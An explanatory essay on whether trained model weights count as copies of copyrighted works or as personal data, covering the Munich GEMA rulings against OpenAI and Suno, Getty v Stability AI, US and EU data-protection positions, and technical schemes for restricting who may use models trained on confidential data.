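The judges first decided whether the lyrics were in the weights. They ruled out chance because the lyrics are long and complex. OpenAI blamed GEMA's prompts, and used a riddle with 13 small tasks to show how a user can provoke an output. The answers included 36 (six times six), "bis" (the initials of the Bank for International Settlements) and "neuer" (the surname of a German goalkeeper). The answers, strung together, formed lines from two of the songs.

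The riddle works like Tyler Cowen's toothpick, because the clues determine every word of the answer. GEMA's prompts contained little more than a title, so the judges thought the riddle helped GEMA's case, which seems right. GEMA ran some of its tests on custom chatbots with an instruction that they knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them in full. The instruction contained no lyrics, so it can't explain where the words came from, even if it steered the chatbots toward reciting them.

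German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if it can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The judges found that the lyrics were fixed in the weights, which sit on physical servers. EU law covers copies "in any form", and the judges saw no reason to exclude a copy that consists of probabilities. An MP3 file discards much of the original sound, and some JPEGs scatter a picture's information across the file, yet both are copies. GEMA therefore didn't have to identify which weights hold the lyrics of "Männer".

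OpenAI described the weights as reflecting relationships and patterns learned from the whole training set. The court didn't reject this description, but it considered the distinction between "storing" and "reflecting patterns" irrelevant as long as the lyrics could be reproduced from the weights.

The lyrics were also indirectly perceptible, because anyone with a screen could get them from the chatbot. The judges added that a copy can exist even if perceiving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the weights. They didn't need this point to decide the case, since simple questions had produced the lyrics, but it makes their definition of a copy much broader.

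An appeal went to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the published judgment records no decision on it.

### Melodies in Suno's model

The same court decided a harder case on 31 July 2026. Suno's music generator turns a written prompt into a finished recording. GEMA sued over the music, but not the lyrics, of five songs and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had trained its models on millions of recordings, including these songs.

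GEMA's staff and lawyers prompted Suno with the original lyrics, the title and a general style such as "Disco, late 70s", but didn't specify a melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt many times and gave the court the one output per song that showed the infringement most strikingly. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so we can calculate a lower limit on how often the model produced a match from the number of prompts. The last column gives this limit, which assumes that only the recording shown to the court matched.

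| Song | Identical prompts | Recordings | Rate if only one matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 352 | 0.3% |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 248 | 0.4% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 28 | 3.6% |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 24 | 4.2% |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 16 | 6.3% |
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain) | 4 | 8 | 12.5% |

GEMA said that other recordings infringed too, so the true rates may be higher.

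Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the results with thousands of complex prompts over several months. LG München I (2026) called this simply false, because only 338 of GEMA's 3,779 prompts concerned the six works. The judges also reasoned that repeating a prompt doesn't steer a model, because the prompt and the weights stay the same and so the probabilities do too.

That is correct about each attempt, but repetition still raises the chance that at least one succeeds, and GEMA could choose the best result. This selection can't supply much of a melody, though. Picking one recording out of 352 adds at most log₂ 352, or about 8.5 bits. If each note of a 40-note melody takes two bits to specify, the whole melody takes 80 bits, so about 71.5 must come from somewhere other than the selection.

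The judges thought the lyrics could not have supplied the melodies. Lyrics affect which syllables fall on a stressed beat, but they don't determine the pitches, harmonies or tempo, and a composer could set the same words to a different tune. If the model produces the original melody, it must have learned it in training. This is a good argument, similar to the one about prompts from books. Its weakness is the test for a match, because the judges asked whether a listener would recognise the song, and many slightly different melodies would pass. As a control, GEMA could have entered the lyrics of songs that Suno hadn't trained on and counted how often the generator produced their melodies.

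The court refused to appoint an expert. It held that whether weights can be a reproduction is a legal question, and that Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs.

Suno also argued that its weights could hold less than 1% of the training data, according to Conventus Law's summary of the case. The judges dismissed this as irrelevant because GEMA had claimed only that the model stored these six works. As the earlier capacity figures show, a limit on how much of the whole collection a model can store is very little evidence about whether it stores six particular songs.

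In the OpenAI case, the court had described memorisation as a complete takeover of the training data. In the Suno case, it accepted a partial takeover, since audio models deliberately discard detail. It again compared the weights to an MP3 and to a JPEG with scattered information. Suno argued for a stricter requirement, under which the work must be in a stable storage state with an address and be repeatedly reproducible from it in any context. The judges replied that full access to the weights provides this. Nobody needed a special "parameter player" to read the weights, because Suno's own generator made the songs audible.

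The company also relied on European case law requiring a protected work to be identifiable with precision. In the leading case, the EU's Court of Justice found the taste of a spreadable cheese too subjective to protect. The Munich judges answered that the requirement concerns what counts as a work, not what counts as a copy.

GEMA lost one of its arguments because of the number of prompts. Making a work available to the public means letting people access it when they choose, and a user who may need 176 prompts can't do that. GEMA still won on a broader right of communication to the public. So in the court's view, the weights can contain a song even if users can't reliably obtain it.

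The judgment wasn't final when the court issued it, and Suno could appeal to the higher court in Munich.

### Does the exception for data mining cover the weights?

A copy in the weights may be legal. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns, trends and correlations. The exception lets developers copy works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has reserved this use.

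The Munich court applies the exception to copies a developer makes while assembling training data, such as when it converts files to another format, but not to works memorised in the finished model. Analysing a song for patterns extracts only information that copyright doesn't protect, whereas memorising it copies the song itself. The judges also refused to extend the exception to memorised works by analogy, because authors would then get no payment for those copies.

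Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) argues that the first judgment confirmed that the exception allows training, provided that it doesn't lead to memorisation. It disagrees with commentators who read the judgment as a ban on unlicensed training. The Suno judgment made the memorisation condition much stricter. The court said that if current technology can't prevent memorisation, training on protected works falls outside the exception entirely.

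That could exclude a lot of training, since every conventionally trained large model described so far had memorised some of its training data. Training with differential privacy, as Google did for VaultGemma, reduces memorisation but makes the model less capable. The court would probably expect the developer to accept this loss of capability, because it assigns the risk of memorisation to the provider alone.

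### Getty's photographs and Stable Diffusion

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not "store or reproduce" Getty's pictures. In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the law blog IPKat, Jakub Wyczik contrasts this finding with the Munich judgment and suggests that courts may be treating the technical form of the representation as decisive.

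The contrast is smaller than it looks because the judge was answering a different question. Getty couldn't show that Stability had trained the model in Britain, so during the trial it dropped its claim about training. It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs, after Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on a rule against importing or dealing in an "infringing copy". Under British law, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

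Getty used this rule to avoid having to prove that its photographs were in the weights. It argued that making Stable Diffusion requires copying the photographs during training, so the finished model is an infringing copy even if it contains none of them. The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that an "article" can be intangible, so weights could in principle qualify. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and that weights which have never stored a photograph are not a copy of it.

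Both courts required the work to be in the weights. In Munich, GEMA presented outputs that matched its songs. In London, Getty didn't claim that the weights stored its photographs, and nobody showed the judge an output as evidence that they did. The results differed mostly because of the evidence and what each side chose to argue.

The English and Munich courts may still differ on the law. Smith described the weights as the product of patterns and features learned in training, and treated this as a reason they weren't a copy. OpenAI gave a similar description in Munich, but the judges there thought it made no difference. It is unclear how an English judge would treat a photograph that the model can reproduce. Carlini and colleagues recovered near-copies of 109 training images from Stable Diffusion, so the finding about Getty's pictures can't be true of every training image. The owner of one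 of those 109 would have a much better case than Getty had.

The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in November 2026. If it adopts Getty's reading of the rule, a model could be an infringing copy because of how it was made, without proof that it contains any of its training data.

### The best case against the Munich reasoning

The critics' strongest argument is about access. Wyczik proposes that a copy exists only when people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. In *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, Zbigniew Okoń describes memorisation as a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive, and asks whether it should count as reproduction.

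An MP3 player needs only the file to play a song, but a language model also needs a prompt, which can contain as little information as a song title or as much as OpenAI's 13-part riddle. The Munich court took this into account when it weighed the evidence, because it relied on simple prompts. But its legal definition doesn't require the prompt to be simple. If full access to the weights is enough to meet that definition, any method of extracting a text may be enough too, however impractical.

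Llama 3.1 70B's weights hold traces of around two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*. Most of that text is practically impossible to extract, so it wouldn't count as a copy under Wyczik's test. It might under the Munich definition, because someone with the weights can detect the traces.

This objection to the broad definition is a good one, but it does little to undermine the result against OpenAI, because asking a chatbot for a song's lyrics is a very ordinary use. The Suno case is harder to decide. Typing lyrics into a field made for them is also normal use, but entering the same prompt 176 times isn't. Under a strict version of Wyczik's test, GEMA might still have won on "Mambo No. 5" but lost on "Atemlos".

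Another objection is that copyright owners don't need the theory that weights are copies, because the real copies are elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critique of the OpenAI judgment, argues that lawyers wrongly treat "training" as one act when it has at least five stages. Developers first collect, clean and tokenise the works, which plainly involves making ordinary copies on disks and in memory. An output that reproduces a song is also an ordinary copy. An author could sue over either without a court having to decide whether the weights are copies.

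Developers can prevent an author from suing over the training copies or the outputs. They can assemble the training data in another country, as Stability did, and filter the outputs. The weights may then be the only thing the author can sue over in their own country. Suno made its training copies in the United States, and the Munich court could rule on them only because GEMA could use a special rule for collecting societies that isn't available to individual songwriters.

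Critics also worry that a small amount of memorised text could give one rights holder power over a model that millions of people use. A court that finds six songs in a model can forbid its operator to keep them in the weights, but the operator has no reliable way to remove only those songs. This seems to me a reason for courts to be careful about remedies, not a reason to deny that the songs are there.

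### The Advocate General's opinion

The EU's Court of Justice could settle much of this for the whole Union, but its first case on generative AI is poorly suited to doing so. The Hungarian news publisher Like Company sued Google because the Gemini chatbot had used its articles. Gemini can fetch articles from the web as it answers, so its answers about them aren't evidence of what the weights contain.

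Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General proposes a decision to the Court before the judges deliberate. Szpunar (2026) advises the Court not to answer the questions about training, which he treats as hypothetical because nothing indicates that Google used the publisher's articles to train Gemini's models. He discusses the questions anyway, but warns that some of his views on them are provisional.

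That discussion includes a part on "the trained model in itself", within a longer analysis of how training involves acts of reproduction. Szpunar then considers whether the mining exception permits those acts and concludes that it generally does, according to the Court's press release, CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). This is friendlier to developers than the Munich court's approach. However, a general exemption for training would only help OpenAI or Suno if it also covered the memorised songs that stay in the finished model, and the Munich judges did not extend the exception to those.

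The opinion doesn't bind the Court, which will give its judgment later. If the judges accept Szpunar's advice that the training questions are inadmissible, they won't rule on the weights. Technology lawyers were already arguing about his approach after the hearing. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* calls one line of his questioning "particularly problematic" and objects to treating statistical patterns as copies.

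### The United States

American copyright law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, by any method now known or later developed, and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of each work it has memorised, because the disk that holds the weights is a material object, the work is fixed in it, and a computer can reproduce the work from it.

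Their definition of memorisation requires only that someone could reconstruct the work from the model by some means, even one that bypasses ordinary generation. Under this definition, a developer can't avoid having a copy by blaming the user or adding a filter. The Munich court cited their essay in both judgments, and the court's remark about full access to the weights amounts to much the same position.

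They also reject the comparison with a video recorder, which can copy any programme a user chooses. A model reproduces some works much better than others because of its training. That seems a fair answer to people who think the user does the copying. The effort needed to get *Nineteen Eighty-Four* out of Llama 3.1 70B would not get *Sandman Slim* out of it.

Lemley and Cooper predict what judges will do rather than argue for what the law should be. They find the statute and the earlier cases "largely unhelpful" because no earlier technology stored information that might or might not produce a copy, depending on a random draw. They expect courts to take a functional approach and conclude that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely outcome under current law. Lemley discloses that he has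 represented AI companies in several of the cases they discuss, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

A functional test would be easy to apply at the extremes. Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of a *Harry Potter* novel, because it can produce nearly all of the book from the first few words, but it wouldn't contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*. Cases in between are harder, because the result depends on how many tries and how long a prompt a judge considers straightforward. Cooper and colleagues criticise both sides in these lawsuits for making sweeping claims about memorisation, and their results for 200 books suggest that judges would have to decide work by work.

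How the developer offers the model could also matter. If a court tests the whole service, it might find no copy in a production model with a good filter, but find one in the same file on someone's laptop. That would be awkward, because the test is supposed to determine what the file contains.

U.S. courts haven't yet decided whether a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. They have generally rejected the claim that a model infringes simply because its developer trained it on protected works. But in August 2024, Judge William Orrick allowed the artists who sued over Stable Diffusion to try to prove that the model contains compressed copies of their pictures. He found that their claim didn't fail at that stage just because the model might hold the pictures as mathematical representations.

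In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup assumed that the models had retained compressed copies of the authors' books, but still held that the training was fair use. Fair use is a flexible American defence in which courts weigh factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. The authors didn't claim that the models' outputs infringed, and Alsup noted that their case would have been different if they had. So even a court that accepts Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument may let the developer keep the model.

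The Munich court had to apply American law to Suno's training in the United States. It rejected fair use because the songs used in training reappeared in Suno's output. It left open whether the weights are a reproduction under American law.

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in a 2025 report that weights can infringe the right of reproduction in a work if the model has retained or memorised a substantial amount of the work's protected expression. This conclusion conflicts with both the artists' claim about "each item in the training dataset" and the companies' claim that there are no copies. The Office's view can influence judges but doesn't bind them.

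### Do weights contain personal data?

The researchers these courts cite were mostly concerned with issues other than copyright. Nicholas Carlini, who led several of the first extraction studies, says he is worried that lawyers on both sides use his papers to argue about copyright. In *Privacy Copyright and Generative Models*, Carlini (2025) explains that he studies memorisation for privacy and security reasons. He gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient data and releases the model, which lets an attacker recover one patient's medical details.

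In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. Training breaks text into tokens, and the weights record relationships between tokens, none of which identifies anyone on its own. A name in an output could be a coincidence, and the known methods of extracting training data could require disproportionate effort. The authority concluded that storing a model isn't processing personal data, even if the developer broke the law in training it. On this view, people could complain about what a chatbot says about them but couldn't demand that anyone correct the weights.

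The argument about tokens is too broad, because it would also apply to the lyrics of "Männer". Those lyrics consist of tokens that mean nothing alone, yet GPT-4 could put them in the right order. Models in the Hubble experiment likewise reproduced personal details from biographies. The argument about effort is better, because European law takes effort into account. A person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, given factors such as cost, time and available technology.

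The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, used that standard in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, it has to meet two conditions, taking into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

- The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
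- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, is insignificant too.

Hamburg gave one answer for all language models, while the Board wants the authorities to examine each model separately. They can look at how the developer selected the training data, whether it used a method such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted extraction and membership inference in tests. A developer may also need stronger evidence for a model that anyone can download than for one that only its own employees use.

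The Board's conditions protect every person in the training data, so a low average risk isn't enough. A developer who relies on tests has to look for the worst cases, which are the hardest to find. Differential privacy is more convincing because its limit covers every record, as long as the same information doesn't appear in many records.

The Board also considered models trained unlawfully. If the weights still contain personal data, a company that deploys the model should check how the developer obtained the data. If the model is anonymous, the unlawful training doesn't affect whether its later use is lawful. Because this gives developers a strong reason to claim anonymity, the authorities have good reason to ask for proof.

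The Court of Justice has since ruled on identifiability in a case that didn't involve AI. An EU agency had sent a consulting firm comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank, with codes in place of the names, and kept the key. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court held that such data can be personal for the sender but not for the recipient, if the recipient has no reasonable way to identify anyone. Applied to weights, this could mean that the same file contains personal data when the developer holds it but not when a customer does, because the developer can prompt the model with text from the training data, which the customer may not have. But the ruling gives little support for that distinction if the model completes a patient's note for anyone who types in the patient's name.

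Copyright and data protection can also give different answers about the same text. If recovering a song takes full access to the weights, the weights may still count as a copy of it in Munich. A patient's address that is equally hard to recover may not be personal data under the Board's opinion, because hardly anyone would make the effort. A paraphrase of a patient's note may be personal data without being a copy, because it discloses the patient's condition but repeats none of the doctor's sentences.

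### The tests side by side

| Body | When do weights contain the work or data? | Evidence it relied on or asks for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich court, *GEMA v OpenAI* | The work is fixed in the weights, and technical means can make it perceptible | Lyrics that came out in response to simple questions | Weights are a copy of nine sets of lyrics |
| Munich court, *GEMA v Suno* | The same, but part of the work is enough | One recognisable recording per song, after 4 to 176 identical prompts | Weights are a copy of five songs and a refrain |
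| High Court in London, *Getty v Stability AI* | The weights store the work or have stored it | No claim by Getty that they did | Weights are not an infringing copy |
| U.S. Copyright Office | The model has retained substantial protected expression | Comments and research on memorisation | Depends on the work |
| Hamburg authority | The weights hold information about an identifiable person | How tokens and training work | Language models store no personal data |
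| European Data Protection Board | The likelihood of getting personal data out by reasonably likely means is more than insignificant | Training records and tests of the particular model | Depends on the model |

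## Who should be allowed to use a model trained on restricted data?

A hospital that trains a model on patient records has to decide who may use it long before any court rules on what the weights contain. With a database, this decision is easy to enforce because each record has a list of people who may read it, and the software checks the list before showing the record. Weights have no separate records to attach these lists to. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that cleanly separating restricted knowledge from a model's general abilities is nearly impossible without making the model worse.

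*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model on its internal documents, including pay policies that only HR may read. Bob works in another department and can't open those files. If he can use the model, he may still learn their contents, perhaps by accident while drafting an email, and perhaps only in paraphrase.

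### The strictest restriction wins

Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft propose that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document used to fine-tune it. If Alice and Charlie can read all the documents but Bob is barred from one, only Alice and Charlie may use the model. The rule doesn't depend on testing what the weights contain, so it also covers latent memorisation and paraphrases, which most tests miss.

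The drawback is that a model trained on all of a company's files might have no permitted users, so the company has to choose the documents and the users together. Suppose it has 100 employees, 1,000 documents that everyone can read, and 5,000 more that only its 20 engineers can read. The company can train a model for everyone on only the 1,000 open documents, but it can train a model for the engineers on all 6,000.

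One way to compare the options is to count the pairs of a user and a document:

- everyone: 100 users × 1,000 documents = 100,000 pairs
- engineers only: 20 users × 6,000 documents = 120,000 pairs

By this count the engineers' model is better, although it shuts out 80 people. Finding the group with the largest count is too slow for a big company, so Bhatt and colleagues suggest a shortcut. For each permission list already in use, a program gathers the documents that everyone on the list can read, then adds any other employees who can read all of them. It keeps the group with the most pairs. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own files.

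The count gives every document equal weight, though some are probably more useful than others. Permissions also change. If Charlie moves to another department and loses access to one document, he loses access to the whole model under this rule.

### What data custodians require

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) extends its restrictions on controlled-access human genomic data, which researchers can use only with its approval, to models trained on that data. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NIH, 2025) classifies generative models and their parameters as "Data Derivatives", which NIH's data agreement already restricts. Researchers may still train such models if NIH has approved that use, but they may share the weights only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved. They can't keep the model when the project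 closes, though they can ask to renew the project.

NIH presented these terms as a stopgap until it issues further guidance. Two months later, its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked how to limit leakage while still promoting widespread innovation.

PhysioNet, which distributes a large collection of hospital records called MIMIC, has a similar rule. Its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tells researchers to treat any model derived from the records as containing sensitive information. Researchers who want to share such a model should do so on PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the records. A later notice, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), prohibits outside AI services from storing the records and tells researchers to check that a service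 won't use them for training. Otherwise the records could end up in weights that PhysioNet doesn't control.

In Britain, approved researchers often analyse health records inside secure research environments, where staff check everything that leaves. DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER*, a project on releasing models from these environments, warned that the models might count as personal data and that the environments had no mature controls for them. The environments have since taken different approaches to these models.

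The Health Informatics Centre (HIC) in Dundee tests each model before release. According to HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, staff first review how the researchers prepared the data and whether they understand the risks. A technical expert with full access to the weights then runs a range of attacks on the model, and HIC decides whether to release it based on the worst results. Even moving a model between two projects inside the environment requires exit and entry checks.

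UK LLC, an environment for data from long-running population studies, doesn't let AI models leave under any circumstances. As of May 2026, its policy also bars researchers from bringing in pre-trained models, so they can't fine-tune a language model of their choice there. UK LLC calls the policy cautious and expects to review it.

A flat ban is easy to apply, but it applies equally to a tiny statistical model and a large language model. Dundee's approach is more proportionate, though a failed attack doesn't prove that a better one would fail too. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. It makes 28 recommendations and assigns each to a person or team. It also includes a compromise between release and refusal, which lets outsiders query the model through a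 secure system without ever receiving the weights.

### Classified government data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that, at the time, companies could use their models on classified data but not train them on it. The training would take place in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see it. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* mentions "unique security risks", because intelligence such as surveillance reports could become part of the model.

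On 1 May 2026, the US government signed agreements with seven companies to run their models on classified networks, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026). The agreements concern using the models, not training them. When an operator puts a classified report in a model's prompt, the weights stay the same, and the operator can delete the report afterwards. Training on the report could leave some of it in the weights for as long as the weights are kept.

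The press reports don't establish that any such training has begun, or how the Pentagon would decide who may use the resulting models. Under the inheritance rule, a model trained on a thousand surveillance reports would be open only to people entitled to read all thousand. A security clearance alone wouldn't be enough, because cleared staff normally see only the material they need for their work.

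### Keeping the text outside the weights

Another option is to leave restricted documents out of training. In a method called retrieval, a search program finds documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The program can first check whether the user has permission to read each document, as a database does. If Bob loses access to a file at noon, the model can't use it to answer his next question.

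The permission check has to cover everyone who will see the answer. Suppose Alice's assistant drafts a reply to Bob and retrieves a file that Alice is allowed to read but Bob is not. Bhatt and colleagues propose that the system check both people's permissions before it uses the file.

With correct permission checks, the weights can't leak the restricted text, because the model never trained on it. The effect on quality is less clear. Bhatt and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning gave models specialist knowledge more effectively than retrieval did. They add that fine-tuned models are cheaper to run because they need shorter prompts. They want companies to use both methods, but they don't measure what a company would lose by using retrieval alone. The loss may be small for a question that one document answers, but it is probably larger for skills that come from thousands of documents,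 such as writing code in the company's own style.

### A firm with ten restricted collections

Suppose a firm wants to train on ten restricted collections, such as contracts, payroll and customer complaints. An employee may have access to any combination of them. Each collection is either included or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or 1,023 without the empty one.

The firm could train one adapter, the small file of extra weights described earlier, for each combination. Or it could train one for each collection and switch on those the employee is entitled to use. The table is based on adapters with 40 million weights at two bytes each.

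| | One adapter per collection | One adapter per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters to train | 10 | 1,023 |
| Adapters trained on any one collection | 1 | 512 |
| Total storage | 0.8 gigabytes | 82 gigabytes |
| Adapters to retrain after deleting one document | 1 | 512 |
| New adapters needed for an eleventh collection | 1 | 1,024 |

Storing 1,023 adapters is practical, but training them isn't, at least for large collections. Storing that many full copies of a 7-billion-weight model instead would take over 14,000 gigabytes. The firm wouldn't need every combination, though, since 300 employees can have at most 300 different sets of permissions. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) likewise expect the number of combinations in use to be much smaller than the maximum.

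Jayaraman and colleagues compared three ways to serve a user who has access to two collections: switching on both adapters at once, merging the two into one, and training a new adapter on both collections together. They used Llama 3.1 8B and a set of short factual questions divided into ten subjects. For each method they measured

utility gap = accuracy with the permitted adapters − accuracy with adapters for other subjects

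A large gap means that permitted users get much better answers than everyone else. Training on both collections together gave a gap of 59 percentage points, compared with 20 for switching on both adapters and 18 for merging them. Training on the collections together is therefore by far the best method, but it also needs the most training. Using only ten adapters is feasible only if the firm accepts worse answers for people with access to several collections.

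If the system identifies the user correctly, all three methods calculate the answer without any weights trained on forbidden collections, so those collections cannot influence it.

### What happens when adapters are mixed

In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) measured how much an adapter retains of its training data and how much mixing adapters can hurt performance. They trained a separate adapter on pages from each of 21 websites, treating each site as a restricted collection. They then gave the models the first half of each page and measured their perplexity on the second half. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

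| Base model | All adapters available | Right adapter forbidden | Best two adapters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

In the first two columns of figures, a program chose the single adapter that seemed most relevant. For three of the four models, averaging two adapters was worse than having no access to the right one, even though the right one was among the two more than 80% of the time. Other ways of merging lose less, but merged adapters don't necessarily keep the full benefit of each.

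For Llama 2, a perplexity of 15.2 is about 3.9 bits per token, and 2.4 is about 1.3, so the right adapter supplied around two thirds of the information needed to write out the rest of the page. That may be an overestimate, since an adapter for the wrong website can make predictions worse than using no adapter. Still, after ten passes over their training text, these adapters evidently held a lot of it, and anyone who received an adapter would receive that information too.

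Merging adapters doesn't remove all the information about their training data. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, merged adapters for two or three subjects and ran a membership inference test on the result. The test distinguished the subjects in the merged adapter from other subjects with an AUC of about 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. They conclude that merging doesn't isolate the collections from one another. An AUC of 0.61 is weak evidence about any one document, but such evidence accumulates over many documents. If the firm averages all ten adapters into one file, only people with access to all ten collections should get that file.

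Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also train a shared adapter that every user receives, so a firm that uses their design has to keep restricted text out of that adapter. The engineering adapter may also learn a payroll memo if somebody pastes it into the engineering department's notes, and then switching off the payroll adapter won't block access to the memo.

### Removable modules

FlexOlmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, applies the same idea with much larger modules. It starts from a public model with 7 billion weights (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, *FlexOlmo*, 2025). Each data owner trains an extra module on their own documents while the public weights stay fixed, then contributes the module without handing over the documents. A small program called a router decides which modules handle each token. To withdraw their data, an owner removes the module and its entry in the router.

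Shi and colleagues tested for leakage using 10,000 mathematics documents. They prompted each model with the first 32 tokens of a document, generated ten continuations, and counted the document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, not trained on the documents | 0.1% |
| Ordinary model trained further on the documents | 1.6% |
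| FlexOlmo with the mathematics module | 0.7% |

The 0.1% comes from openings with only one natural continuation. After subtracting it, we can attribute FlexOlmo's reproduction of about 60 of the 10,000 documents to the module. Shi and colleagues tested the mathematics collection because it was their smallest and they trained on it three times, so they expect lower rates for their other collections. They advise owners of private data to train their modules with differential privacy.

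The full model, with seven modules for simulated private collections, averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller test with three such modules, it averaged 47.8. A model trained on the same data without restrictions scored 51.5, using twice as much computing. With equal computing and half the data, the unrestricted model scored 46.3. Keeping the collections separate lowers quality somewhat, but much less than leaving them out. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model became worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks.

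### Why differential privacy suits hospitals better than firms

Training with differential privacy kept Google's VaultGemma from reproducing any of the passages tested, but also made it much worse at trivia than an ordinary model of the same size.

Bhatt and colleagues doubt that differential privacy can replace permissions inside a company. A secret strategy may appear in a thousand related documents, and the guarantee weakens as the number of documents grows. To get ε = 2 for a group of 1,000 documents, the company would need ε = 0.002 for each one, and the model could then learn almost nothing from them. The method also hides the documents from everyone, including the people the company built the model for, who are entitled to read them.

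A hospital is in a different position if it wants to release a model that predicts which patients will need intensive care. Users don't need information about any particular patient in the training data, and each of those patients may have only a few records. Limiting what the model learns from each one therefore reduces its usefulness much less, although patients with rare conditions may still get worse predictions.

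### Telling a model to refuse

Jayaraman and colleagues tried access control by prompt as a comparison and found it ineffective. This approach, which would be cheaper, trains one model on everything and instructs it not to discuss certain subjects with certain users.

Telling a model what not to reveal doesn't remove the text from its weights, just as training Llama 3.1 405B as a chatbot didn't remove the books it had memorised. The weights also don't record which document a fact came from. If the model tells Bob what new analysts earn, the figure could come from a public job advertisement or from the restricted pay file. Bhatt and colleagues make the same point about output filters, which can recognise a salary in a model's answer but can't determine whether the user was entitled to see its source.

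Some designs use a secret key instead. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, train one adapter on the full data and another on a version with personal details masked. Requests with a valid key go to the full adapter, and all others go to the masked one. In their tests, every request went to the correct adapter. This is stronger than an instruction because the full adapter plays no part in answering someone without the key. But the key only controls access to the adapter and doesn't change what the adapter has learned. Their threat model also assumes that attackers see only the system's answers, not the adapter's weights.

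*SecureGate* (2026) tested such a key on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. An attacker with a valid key inferred personal details with 20.00% accuracy, compared with 2.44% for an attacker without one. The lower figure could reflect lucky guesses or details that the masking missed. Running the same test on a model never trained on these cases would help to tell which.

### Does strict inheritance block useful research?

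Medical researchers have a serious objection to strict inheritance. If NIH's terms prevent a laboratory from publishing a model, other scientists can't check the laboratory's results, and hospitals without their own data can't use the model. BIDMC's *Risks of Sharing De-Identified Health Care Data for Research Purposes Are Low* (2022) describes a study of datasets, not models, but the researchers' argument also applies to models. They complain that debates about privacy leave out the patients whom medical data represents poorly, who would probably benefit most from sharing.

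The measured leakage is often low, too. FlexOlmo reproduced fewer than 1% of the documents in a test meant to be unfavourable, and one exposure to a document usually leaves only a faint trace. For very small models, size alone can settle most of the question. A formula with 20 weights of 32 bits each can hold at most 640 bits, or 0.064 bits for each of 10,000 patients. It makes little sense to guard such a formula as if it were the patients' files. (Some small models do need guarding, because methods such as nearest-neighbour prediction store the training records themselves.)

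For large models the objection is weaker. If FlexOlmo's 10,000 documents had been patient notes, 0.7% would be 70 patients, and the low average would not protect them. A custodian also can't take back weights that people have downloaded, even if researchers later find a better way to extract the notes. Before publishing a model, a hospital could let researchers query it under supervision, without downloading it, while it tests whether a wider release is safe. The BIDMC study's team was adding safeguards of this kind to datasets like MIMIC.

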